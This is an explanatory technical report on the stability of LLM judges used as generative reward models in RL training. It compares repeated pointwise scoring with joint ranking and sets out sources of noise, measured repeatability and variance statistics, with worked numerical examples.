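# Judge stability in generative reward models: repeated pointwise scoring compared with joint ranking

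## What is a generative reward model, and how does it turn judgments into rewards?

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another language model's answers by writing assessments of them. A program then extracts a number from each assessment and uses it as the reward, which training tries to increase. Developers use these judges in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trying things and getting feedback rather than by copying examples.

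During training, the model receives a question and generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token is sampled at random from the model's predictions, so the same question can produce different answers, and the training program collects several. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group, often of eight. Every rollout receives a reward. The program then adjusts the model to make the token choices in the better-rewarded rollouts more likely, and moves on to the next question.

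The simplest source of rewards is a verifier, a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known correct one. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, automatic tests can serve as the verifier. Such a verifier gives the same answer the same reward every time.

But a verifier needs a reference answer, and many requests to language models have none, so a judge takes the verifier's place. *RankBuffer* (2026) points out that an open-ended request may have many valid responses and no unique reference to check them against. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) work on two such tasks, writing and roleplay, where quality has several interacting dimensions that nobody can fully specify in advance.

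Even with an answer key, a correct final answer may not mean a good response. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a rollout whose reasoning derives −11 but whose final boxed answer is 10. The verifier gives it full reward because 10 matches the key. When they trained a model on image-based questions with a verifier alone, its accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions with a right answer and reasoning that did not support it also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. Without those cases, accuracy barely changed (47.3% before, 47.4% after). A language model counted the unsupported answers, so the exact figures may be off, but the direction is clear. In this setting, a judge works alongside the verifier to separate well-reasoned correct answers from lucky ones.

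### Scalar and generative reward models

The older design, the scalar reward model, produces a reward without writing a judgment. Many papers call it discriminative. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is usually built, by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. The standard training data are pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and training pushes the preferred answer's number above the rejected one's.

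A scalar model involves no sampling, so it gives the same question and answer the same reward every time, apart from small rounding differences. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used inference program, generated different text for the same input when the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once) changed, even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Rounding differences can have large effects on generated text because one changed token can alter everything after it. In a scalar model, they would normally change the reward only slightly.

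A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to write text. To score single answers, Jia and colleagues used a prompt that tells the judge to act as an expert evaluator and defines certain scores: 1.0 for a clear and sound derivation, 0.5 for partly valid reasoning with noticeable gaps, and 0.0 for missing or nonsensical reasoning. The judge must write short feedback and then a score between 0 and 1, which a program extracts.

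In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) model the judge's output as two random draws. The judge first samples a critique, with a probability that depends on the question and the answer, and then a score, with a probability that also depends on the critique. They therefore treat the score of a fixed answer as a random quantity. Each judge call yields one sample of it, so a second call on the same answer may yield a different score.

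Some systems, such as the generative model in *RRC* (2026), compute the reward from the probability the model assigns to the tokens that express a preference, without sampling a verdict. How much randomness this removes depends on what comes before the verdict. In one design that Liu and colleagues describe, the model first samples a chain of reasoning and the program then reads the probability of "yes", so the reward still varies with the reasoning.

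Generative reward models are noisier and slower than scalar ones, but people use them mostly because they tend to judge better. Liu and colleagues conclude that in some reasoning settings generative models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model, and the written critique lets people see what the verdict is based on. In *RRC*'s experiments, a generative model was clearly better at ranking answers than a scalar model trained on the same preference data, but most of that advantage disappeared when its output was used as a score in reinforcement learning. So the way a judgment is converted into a number can matter about as much as the quality of the judge.

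### Three ways to judge a group

In **pointwise scoring**, the judge scores each answer in a separate call that contains no other answer, so eight answers need eight calls. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the group, which is one reason *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, gives for preferring pointwise rewards in training.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two answers per call and picks the better one. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026) is typical. The judge sees responses A and B and chooses A, B or a tie, with a tie worth half a point to each. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution in case the order affects the verdict. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, and the plain-language summary of *IRPM* gives a figure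 of nearly 5,000 comparisons for 100 answers. Song and colleagues mention knockout tournaments as a shortcut, as well as a method that compares the answers with a single reference drawn from among them, which would take seven calls for a group of eight.

In **joint ranking**, the judge receives all the answers in one call and puts them in order, with ties if the prompt permits.

| Format | Answers in one call | Calls for a group of eight | Times the judge reads each answer |
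|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Pairwise, every pair once | 2 | 28 | 7 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 2 | 56 | 14 |
| Joint ranking | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, since a joint call has a much longer prompt than a pointwise one. Compared with pointwise scoring, joint ranking mainly saves seven repetitions of the instructions and seven separate written assessments.

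The literature uses the word "pointwise" in two senses. Some papers apply it to any judge that outputs one score per answer, even when several answers share the prompt. DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that DeepSeek introduced in 2025, can score one answer or several in a single prompt. Liu and colleagues list it as pointwise, while Song and colleagues list it as pairwise. Neither label is exactly wrong, but the difference matters a lot for stability, because whatever happens in a call affects every answer in its prompt. In this report, pointwise scoring means scoring each answer in a separate call, even if a method's own paper uses the word differently.

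Some methods combine features of pointwise scoring and joint ranking. *RankBuffer*, for example, stores a scale of earlier answers to each question. One call places each new answer on that scale, and a further joint call orders any answers that landed in the same gap. Its training run used 36,900 calls for about 4,000 groups of eight, or a little over nine calls per group. Each placing call covers only one new answer, but it isn't strictly pointwise because the prompt also contains older answers.

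### From rewards to advantages

The training program does not use the raw rewards directly. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, it first converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a completion compares with other completions for the same prompt.

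To compute the standard deviation, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, while *RankBuffer* divides it by the group size minus one. In a group of four, *RankBuffer*'s method makes every advantage about 13% smaller and changes nothing else. The figures below use *Klear-Reasoner*'s method.

Suppose a judge gives four answers the rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The first row of the table shows the resulting advantages, and the other rows change the rewards in different ways.

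| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.255 | +1.18, +0.39, 0, −1.57 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 (all raised by 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.255 | +1.18, +0.39, 0, −1.57 |
| 0.58, 0.56, 0.55, 0.51 (gaps shrunk tenfold) | 0.55 | 0.0255 | +1.18, +0.39, 0, −1.57 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 (third answer raised by 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.269 | +0.93, +0.19, +0.56, −1.67 |

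Adding 0.2 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 0.2 and is subtracted from each reward. A judge that scores every answer in a group too high by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the advantages. But if only the third answer's reward rises by 0.2, its advantage goes from 0 to +0.56, and the advantages of the other three answers fall even though their rewards haven't changed.

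The third row shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps, so rewards within 0.07 of each other affect the model as strongly as rewards spread over 0.7. This division also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.02 on one answer in the third row has the same effect as an error of 0.2 in the first. *RankBuffer* reports that pointwise rewards within a group often cluster on a narrow part of the scale, so this is a practical concern.

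When all the rewards in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With a verifier, this happens whenever all eight of the model's answers to a question are correct, however much their reasoning differs.

### From a ranking to rewards

A joint ranking contains no numbers that could serve as rewards, only an order, so the program has to make some. The rule below comes from Jia and colleagues, who also ran the direct comparison between joint ranking and pointwise scoring. They rank only the answers that the verifier has passed. Call the number of those answers K. Each answer earns one point for every answer ranked below it and half a point for every answer tied with it, and the total is divided by the number of rivals:

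raw score = (answers ranked below + ½ × answers tied with it) ÷ (K − 1)

reward = raw score − mean raw score of the ranked answers

If the judge ranks four correct answers with A first, B and C tied, and D last, A has three answers below it and gets a raw score of 3 ÷ 3 = 1. B and C each have one answer below them and one tie, which counts as half, so each scores 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5. D has nothing below it and scores 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives rewards of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

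The mean is always 0.5 because each pair of answers contributes exactly one point, which goes to the winner or is split in a tie, whatever the order. The rewards therefore sum to zero across the correct answers and stay between −0.5 and +0.5. If the judge ties everything, every reward is zero. Computing the rewards takes only arithmetic on a single ranking, with no further judge calls.

Jia and colleagues then add this ranking reward to the verifier's reward of 1 for each correct answer, while incorrect answers stay at 0. If A, B, C and D belong to a group of eight whose other four answers are wrong, the total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and four zeros. With the verifier alone, all four correct answers would have had an advantage of +1. With the ranking reward added, A's advantage is +1.79, B and C each have +0.89, and D has 0, so training no longer reinforces D's reasoning even though its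 answer is right. The advantage of each wrong answer changes from −1 to −0.89.

Other rules for turning ranks into rewards often have much the same effect. *RankBuffer* spaces its rewards evenly from −1 for the worst answer to +1 for the best. Without ties, these rewards are exactly double those above, and the GRPO division cancels the doubling if the ranking is the only source of reward.

A ranking does not show how much better one answer is than another, so the reward is the same whether A is far better than B or only slightly better. The problem is worst in small sets. If the group has only two correct answers, the winner gets +0.5 and the loser −0.5, however close they are. If the judge cannot reliably tell them apart and does not declare a tie, each answer's reward can change by a full point from one call to the next.

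## Why does the same judge give the same answer different rewards?

A judge writes its critique and score one token at a time, and chance can affect each token. Two calls on the same answer use the same judge and prompt, but the program can pick different tokens, and on most servers the last few digits of the calculation behind each pick can also differ.

### From token probabilities to a score

Before each token, the judge computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

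probability of token i = exp(logit of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the judge compute new logits for the next one. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits as they are. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, so more of the probability goes to the top token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

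Suppose the judge has finished its critique and written "0.", so the next token is the first decimal digit of the score. Four digits are plausible, with logits of 2.0 for 7, 1.5 for 8, 0.5 for 6 and −0.5 for 5.

| Temperature | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.8 | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that two calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 12% | 52% | 32% | 0.71 | 0.077 | 39% |
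| 0.5 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 70% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.052 | 56% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the temperature cuts the standard deviation of the scores by about a third and barely changes their average, but two calls still disagree 44% of the time.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a paper on models that flatter their users, measured how temperature affects a real judge, which scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The mean scores tracked the true level of sycophancy equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. However, the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, and each mean combined five calls. Rollouts from one model on one question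 usually lie much closer together, and plain pointwise scoring gives each one only a single call.

Sampling can cause most of the variation even when the judge writes almost nothing. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays at least three times each at temperature 0.7. The judges returned only a compact set of scores, with a limit of 100 tokens, which left little room for a critique. Based on some extra calls at temperature 0, Sunkavalli attributes most of the repeat variance to sampling.

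The program that extracts the score can add variation too. On the Portuguese essays in that study, each part-score had to be a multiple of 40, and the program rounded any other value to the nearest multiple, so a small difference in the judge's output could become a jump of 40 points. Extraction can also fail. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable because the judge's text hit its length limit before reaching the verdict. The pilot's unusually small reasoning budget probably made the problem worse, and forcing the output into a fixed structure nearly eliminated it. In training, an answer with an unreadable verdict gets whatever default the program assigns.

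### How a critique carries variation into the score

Most generative judges write a critique before giving a score, and each token affects what comes next. If a judge has a 99% chance of choosing its top token at each of 200 steps, it has only a 13% chance of doing so every time. Most departures just change the wording, but a few can change the score substantially. One critique may continue with "the derivation is sound" and another with "however, step 3 drops a minus sign", which makes a score of 0.8 very unlikely.

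Song and colleagues' description of judging as two draws, first a critique and then a score, allows the repeat variance to be split into two parts:

repeat variance = average variance of the score for a fixed critique + variance of the average score across critiques

Suppose the critique catches the sign error in four calls out of five, and scores average 0.3 when it does and 0.8 when it doesn't. In both cases, the score token adds a standard deviation of 0.05. The score token then contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, and the critique contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04, or 94% of the total. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.21. Choosing the score token greedily would only lower that to 0.20, because most of the variance arises before the judge reaches the score.

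The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026). Yorke used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult prompts. He kept the answers to 500 prompts fixed and reran GPT-4.1 as the judge, at temperature 0, under each of eight sets of instructions. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the two verdicts together determined whether the prompt counted as a win, a tie or a loss. A rerun changed this outcome on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts in the four setups where the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and on 2.0% to 7.0% in the four that asked for the verdict alone.

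The two formats differed in other ways, so the critique may not explain the whole gap. With Arena-Hard's own criteria, the verdict-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, and the judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. But the gap was just as large when Yorke tested criteria that put accuracy first and never asked for a reference answer. With those criteria, 19.3% of outcomes changed when the judge reasoned first and 2.0% when it didn't.

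In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with a news article, and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed how well each judge agreed with itself. They ran three open-weight judges three times each at temperature 0.6 and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two of the judges are reasoning models that think before answering anyway, so their results aren't surprising. The third, Llama 3.1 70B, had an alpha of just 0.33 with an ordinary prompt that asked for a single number and 0.32 with step-by-step reasoning. So with sampling switched on, a judge can agree poorly with itself even when it isn't asked for a critique.

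### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Even at temperature 0, rounding differences can change the text that a hosted model produces. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of terms for every token.

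Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, argues that the main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up each sum, which changes the rounding. Users can't see or control how busy the server is, so from their side the rounding varies at random. A more common explanation is that graphics chips run thousands of calculations at once, which may finish in an unpredictable order. The post argues that this isn't the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

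These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the two highest logits are 2.000 and 1.999, a rounding difference can swap their order. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

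A long critique contains far more places where two tokens are nearly tied than a bare verdict does. This would explain why Yorke's judge was much less repeatable when it reasoned first, even though the temperature was 0 throughout.

People who run the judge on their own machines can fix this. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used inference program, adopted the approach the same month. People who rent a judge through a commercial service generally can't make this change, and such services may have other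 sources of variation. Ayyagari lists differences in hardware and, for models that send each token through only some of their parts, routing that depends on other users' requests, but did not test which mattered.

But identical output does not make a judgment reliable. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) calls the result of a fixed random seed or deterministic settings "fixed randomness", because the output is still a single sample from the judge's distribution. In one test, three judges each gave 100 judgments per question at temperature 0.25, with only the seed changing. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1 depending on the run, and someone who had fixed the seed would have seen only one of those values.

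If an answer contains a sign error, a fully deterministic judge will either catch it every time or miss it every time. If the judge misses it, the repeat variance is zero and the reward is consistently wrong. Another rollout may contain the same mistake in slightly different words, and the judge may catch it there. The rewards then vary between equally good answers rather than between repeated calls on one answer, so rerunning the judge on the same answer can't reveal the variation.

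Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that their judges were less accurate with sampling turned off. On the summary task, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 69.3% for a DeepSeek-R1 model and from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen3-32B. They see a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the evidence for it is weak because each drop is no larger than the typical difference between sampled runs. The gain from combining samples is clearer, as a majority vote over three sampled runs beat the average single run for all three judges, with accuracies of 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6% respectively.

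### How much do judges vary in practice?

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends heavily on the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarizes earlier work, giving rates of identical verdicts above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1. Other measurements fall well outside that range.

Some of the lowest figures come from Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which the judge picks the better of two assistants or declares a tie. Over three runs, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for the DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B, all below the usual threshold of 0.8 for good agreement. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Its alpha was higher, at 0.788, on the summary task, which has two possible labels.

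A judge with a narrower task can be far steadier at a similar temperature. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compares one item at a time with the corresponding item in a reference list and marks it correct or incorrect. They rescored the answers of three models five times at temperature 0.7, and 86.3% to 89.9% of the answers got the same score in all five runs.

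Easy cases probably raise those figures. In the original scoring of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the 86.3% figure, 39.2% of answers received a score of zero. If none of those zeros ever changed, the score changed at least once on about 23% of the remaining answers, even though the judge only has to check short facts against a key.

Ayyagari compared four judges at temperature 0, repeating every judgment ten times on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard and the similar benchmark AlpacaEval 2, each judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, each judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari then checked which of two models had the higher score on each question. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

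| Judge | Verdict changed, Arena-Hard | Verdict changed, AlpacaEval 2 | Higher-scoring model changed, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The last column is closest to pointwise scoring in training because it depends on the difference between two scores from separate calls. It uses only the first turn of each conversation and counts a change from a lead to a tie. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell whether scoring answers separately caused the higher rates for the two Sonnet models. The newest judge, Sonnet 4.6, was steadier than its predecessor on one benchmark and less steady on the other, so a newer judge isn't necessarily more repeatable.

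Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an explanation before each verdict, as the other judges did, but its verdicts almost never changed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used the same model to score how misaligned a model's answers were, and 94% of its scores were identical over three runs at temperature 0. A written critique therefore doesn't always make a judge unstable, even on a commercial service. The platform Ayyagari used may have reused some stored responses, which would make all the judges in that study look steadier than they are.

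The average rates also don't show that the changes are concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its verdict on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of coin flips. More runs reveal more of these unstable comparisons, so the share of verdicts that stay identical over three runs isn't comparable with the share over ten, or over the 50 that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used.

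Yorke also found that outcomes changed most often near ties. When a separate run had rated the two answers as exactly equal, rerunning the default setup changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when that run had given one answer a clear advantage. Yorke deliberately chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many of the comparisons were close, which helps explain why the default setup's overall rate of 21.2% is so much higher than Ayyagari's figures. Most of the changes moved a prompt into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

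### Why averages stay steady while single verdicts move

In Yorke's three runs of the default setup, the overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. These similar scores hide the fact that a fifth of the outcomes changed between runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of one model and 49 in favor of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

If n scores each have independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n. Averaging over the 9,045 answers in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's benchmark therefore reduces the noise by a factor of about 95. More than a tenth of the individual scores changed over the five runs, but no model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

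Even average scores may not separate models that perform similarly. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighboring models in the ranking.

In training, each answer's own score determines its advantage, so this kind of averaging doesn't reduce the noise. Suppose two answers to the same question would average 0.74 and 0.68 over many calls, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, about what the score token alone produced at temperature 1 in the first example. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. If the noise follows a bell curve, the worse answer gets the higher reward about 30% of the time. If two models differ by the same 0.06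 in their average score on a 500-question benchmark, the standard deviation of that difference is only 0.005, so the judge's randomness would almost never reverse the ranking.

Some of the noise also cancels out over thousands of training updates, since random errors push the model in different directions. But there is probably more noise in training than in benchmarks. The rollouts in a group come from the same model answering the same question, so many are close in quality, and judges are least consistent when comparing answers of similar quality. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnifies that noise.

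## How is judge stability measured?

To measure how steady a judge is, a tester can run it several times on the same answers and see how far the rewards move. The simplest summary is the repeat variance. The tester judges every answer R times with the same prompt and settings, computes the variance of each answer's R rewards, and averages over the answers:

variance for one answer = sum of (reward − that answer's mean reward)² ÷ (R − 1)

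repeat variance = average of these variances over all answers

Suppose a judge scores one answer four times and gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.725 and the squared deviations add up to 0.0675. Dividing by the number of calls, R = 4, gives a variance of 0.0169, while dividing by R − 1 = 3 gives 0.0225. R − 1 is the better choice because the mean comes from the same four scores and so lies closer to them than the judge's true average does. Dividing by R therefore underestimates the variance on average, by a quarter when there are four calls. Jia and colleagues found a repeat variance of 0.026 for pointwise scoring and 0.016 for joint ranking. They don't say which divisor they used, but the choice would change both figures by the same proportion.

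A variance is also half the average squared difference between two independent draws. With a repeat variance of 0.0225, the scores from two calls on the same answer therefore typically differ by about √(2 × 0.0225), or 0.21.

Four calls give very little information about how much a judge's score for a single answer varies. Suppose this judge has an 80% chance of giving 0.8 and a 20% chance of giving 0.5, so the true variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.0144. Four calls can produce only three estimates, none of which equals the true variance. All four calls agree 41% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 and makes the judge look perfectly stable. One call differs from the other three 44% of the time, which gives 0.0225, and the calls split evenly 15% of the time, which gives 0.03.

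Averaging over many answers removes most of this noise. With 500 answers as noisy as this one, the typical error in the overall figure would be about 4%. This assumes that errors are independent across answers, which is reasonable for pointwise scoring. In joint ranking, one call sets the rewards of a whole group, so the precision depends more on the number of groups than on the number of answers.

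For yes-or-no verdicts, papers often report agreement instead of variance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested judges that check answers against a list of criteria. They ran each judgment five times and counted how many of the ten pairs of calls agreed. Four yeses and one no give six agreeing pairs, or 60%. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the share of disagreeing pairs is twice the variance (with R − 1 as the divisor), so the two measures carry the same information.

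All of these figures measure only the variation under a fixed prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating a single prompt would not have revealed. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a verdict stayed the same when the instructions changed from strict to neutral to permissive. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but judges that gave a verdict and then a critique were the most stable under changed instructions in seven of eight settings.

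### Separating noise from signal

The rewards in a group vary for two reasons. The judge is inconsistent, and it also rates some answers higher than others on average. The law of total variance says that the two parts simply add up:

total variance = repeat variance + between-answer variance

The between-answer variance here is the variance of the averages that the answers would get over many calls. Take a group of four answers, each scored four times:

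| Answer | Scores in four calls | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.0067 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |
| D | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.0133 |

The repeat variance is the average of the last column, 0.0106. The variance of the four means is 0.0322, which includes a quarter of the repeat variance because each mean averages four calls. Subtracting 0.0106 ÷ 4 leaves a between-answer variance of 0.0296, so the total variance is 0.0402. About 74% of that total comes from consistent differences between the answers, and the other 26% is noise. Someone who scored each answer only once could estimate the total but couldn't split it into these two parts.

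Unfortunately, the literature uses "reward variance" for both parts. Jia and colleagues use it for repeat variance, which they want to be low. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the variance of rewards across the answers a model is likely to give to one prompt. They want it to be high, since they prove that training is slow when it is very low. So one paper can praise a method for reducing reward variance and another can praise a method for increasing it, without any disagreement between them. (A footnote in Razin and colleagues' paper warns of yet another meaning, the variance of gradient estimates.)

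Razin and colleagues assume that a reward model gives an answer the same reward every time, so their variance contains no repeat noise. Applying their definition to a generative judge, with one call per answer, would give the total variance, which includes repeat noise, so an erratic judge would seem to separate answers well. Repeated calls on the same answer can prevent this mistake. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose a way to combine a judge's verdicts on many criteria into one reward. They count it as an advantage that their rewards vary more within a group and contain fewer ties. But they also had the judge give three independent verdicts on each criterion, and on average only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus.

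How much noise matters depends on how far apart the answers' scores are. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about GRPO, where noise in a fixed answer's score does damage when it is large relative to the true reward differences within the group. A repeat variance of 0.01 matters little if the answers' average scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, but it is a serious problem if they all lie between 0.70 and 0.75.

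### What would a judge with no information score?

Low repeat variance is useful only if the judge also tells answers apart. A judge that gives every answer 0.5 has a perfect repeat variance of zero, but its scores give the model nothing to learn from. The same is true of a judge that declares every group a tie.

Zhang and colleagues measure tied rewards in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that receive identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward. In one of their examples, six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%, but the group isn't uniform, so it still provides a training signal. When they replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the tie rate fell in all eight settings and agreement between repeated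 calls rose in seven, so reducing ties doesn't always make a judge less stable.

For comparison, an uninformative judge that picks each score uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have a repeat variance of about 0.083. Its mean score is 1/2 and its mean squared score is 1/3, so the variance is 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12.

For joint ranking, suppose the judge puts K answers in a random order without ties. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, an answer's raw score is the number of answers below it divided by K − 1. The number below is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, and such a number has a variance of (K² − 1) ÷ 12. Dividing the scores by K − 1 divides the variance by (K − 1)², and since K² − 1 = (K − 1)(K + 1), the result is:

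variance of a random strict ranking = (K + 1) ÷ (12 × (K − 1))

Subtracting the group mean of 0.5 from every score changes nothing.

| Judge with no information | Repeat variance |
|---|---|
| Uniform random score from 0 to 1 | 0.083 |
| Random strict ranking of 2 answers | 0.250 |
| Random strict ranking of 4 answers | 0.139 |
| Random strict ranking of 8 answers | 0.107 |

With two answers, a random ranking has the highest repeat variance possible on a scale of length 1, because each reward is always at one end or the other. As the number of answers K grows, the variance falls toward 1/12. When both judges respond at random, ranking therefore has higher repeat variance than scoring, at least if the scores are spread over the whole scale, so rankings have no built-in advantage on this measure.

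A repeat variance below these values doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that gives 0.7 or 0.8 with equal probability has a repeat variance of only 0.0025, about 33 times lower than the uniform judge's, but its scores are just as uninformative. Pointwise scores often cluster in a narrow part of the scale, so a poor pointwise judge can have a variance far below 0.083. Allowing ties also lowers the variance of random rankings. If a judge ranks two answers by choosing at random among the first, the second and a tie, the repeat variance falls from 0.25 to 0.167.

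A strict ranking assigns the same set of rewards on every call, and only their order can change, so the total variance in a group of K is always the value in the table. Subtracting the repeat variance from that total gives the between-answer variance without any further measurement. If a judge ranks groups of four with a repeat variance of 0.03, noise makes up 0.03 ÷ 0.139, or 22%, of the total. Pointwise scores have no fixed total variance, so the same 0.03 could be a small part of the total or all of it.

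### Statistics that put noise in proportion

Several standard statistics compare the variation in a judge's repeated scores for the same response with another quantity, so that a judge doesn't appear stable merely because it uses a small part of the scale.

The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is a reliability coefficient equal to the between-answer variance divided by the total variance. *Metric Match* (2026) describes it as the extent to which the total variance comes from differences between groups rather than within them. Here, each group would be the repeated scores of one answer. A value of 1 means no noise, and 0 means only noise. In the example with answers A to D, the ICC was 0.74. Multiplying all rewards by a constant c multiplies every variance by c², as Razin and colleagues note, but this factor cancels in the ratio. A judge that scores out of 10 therefore has the same ICC as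 one that gives the same scores divided by 10, even though its repeat variance is 100 times higher.

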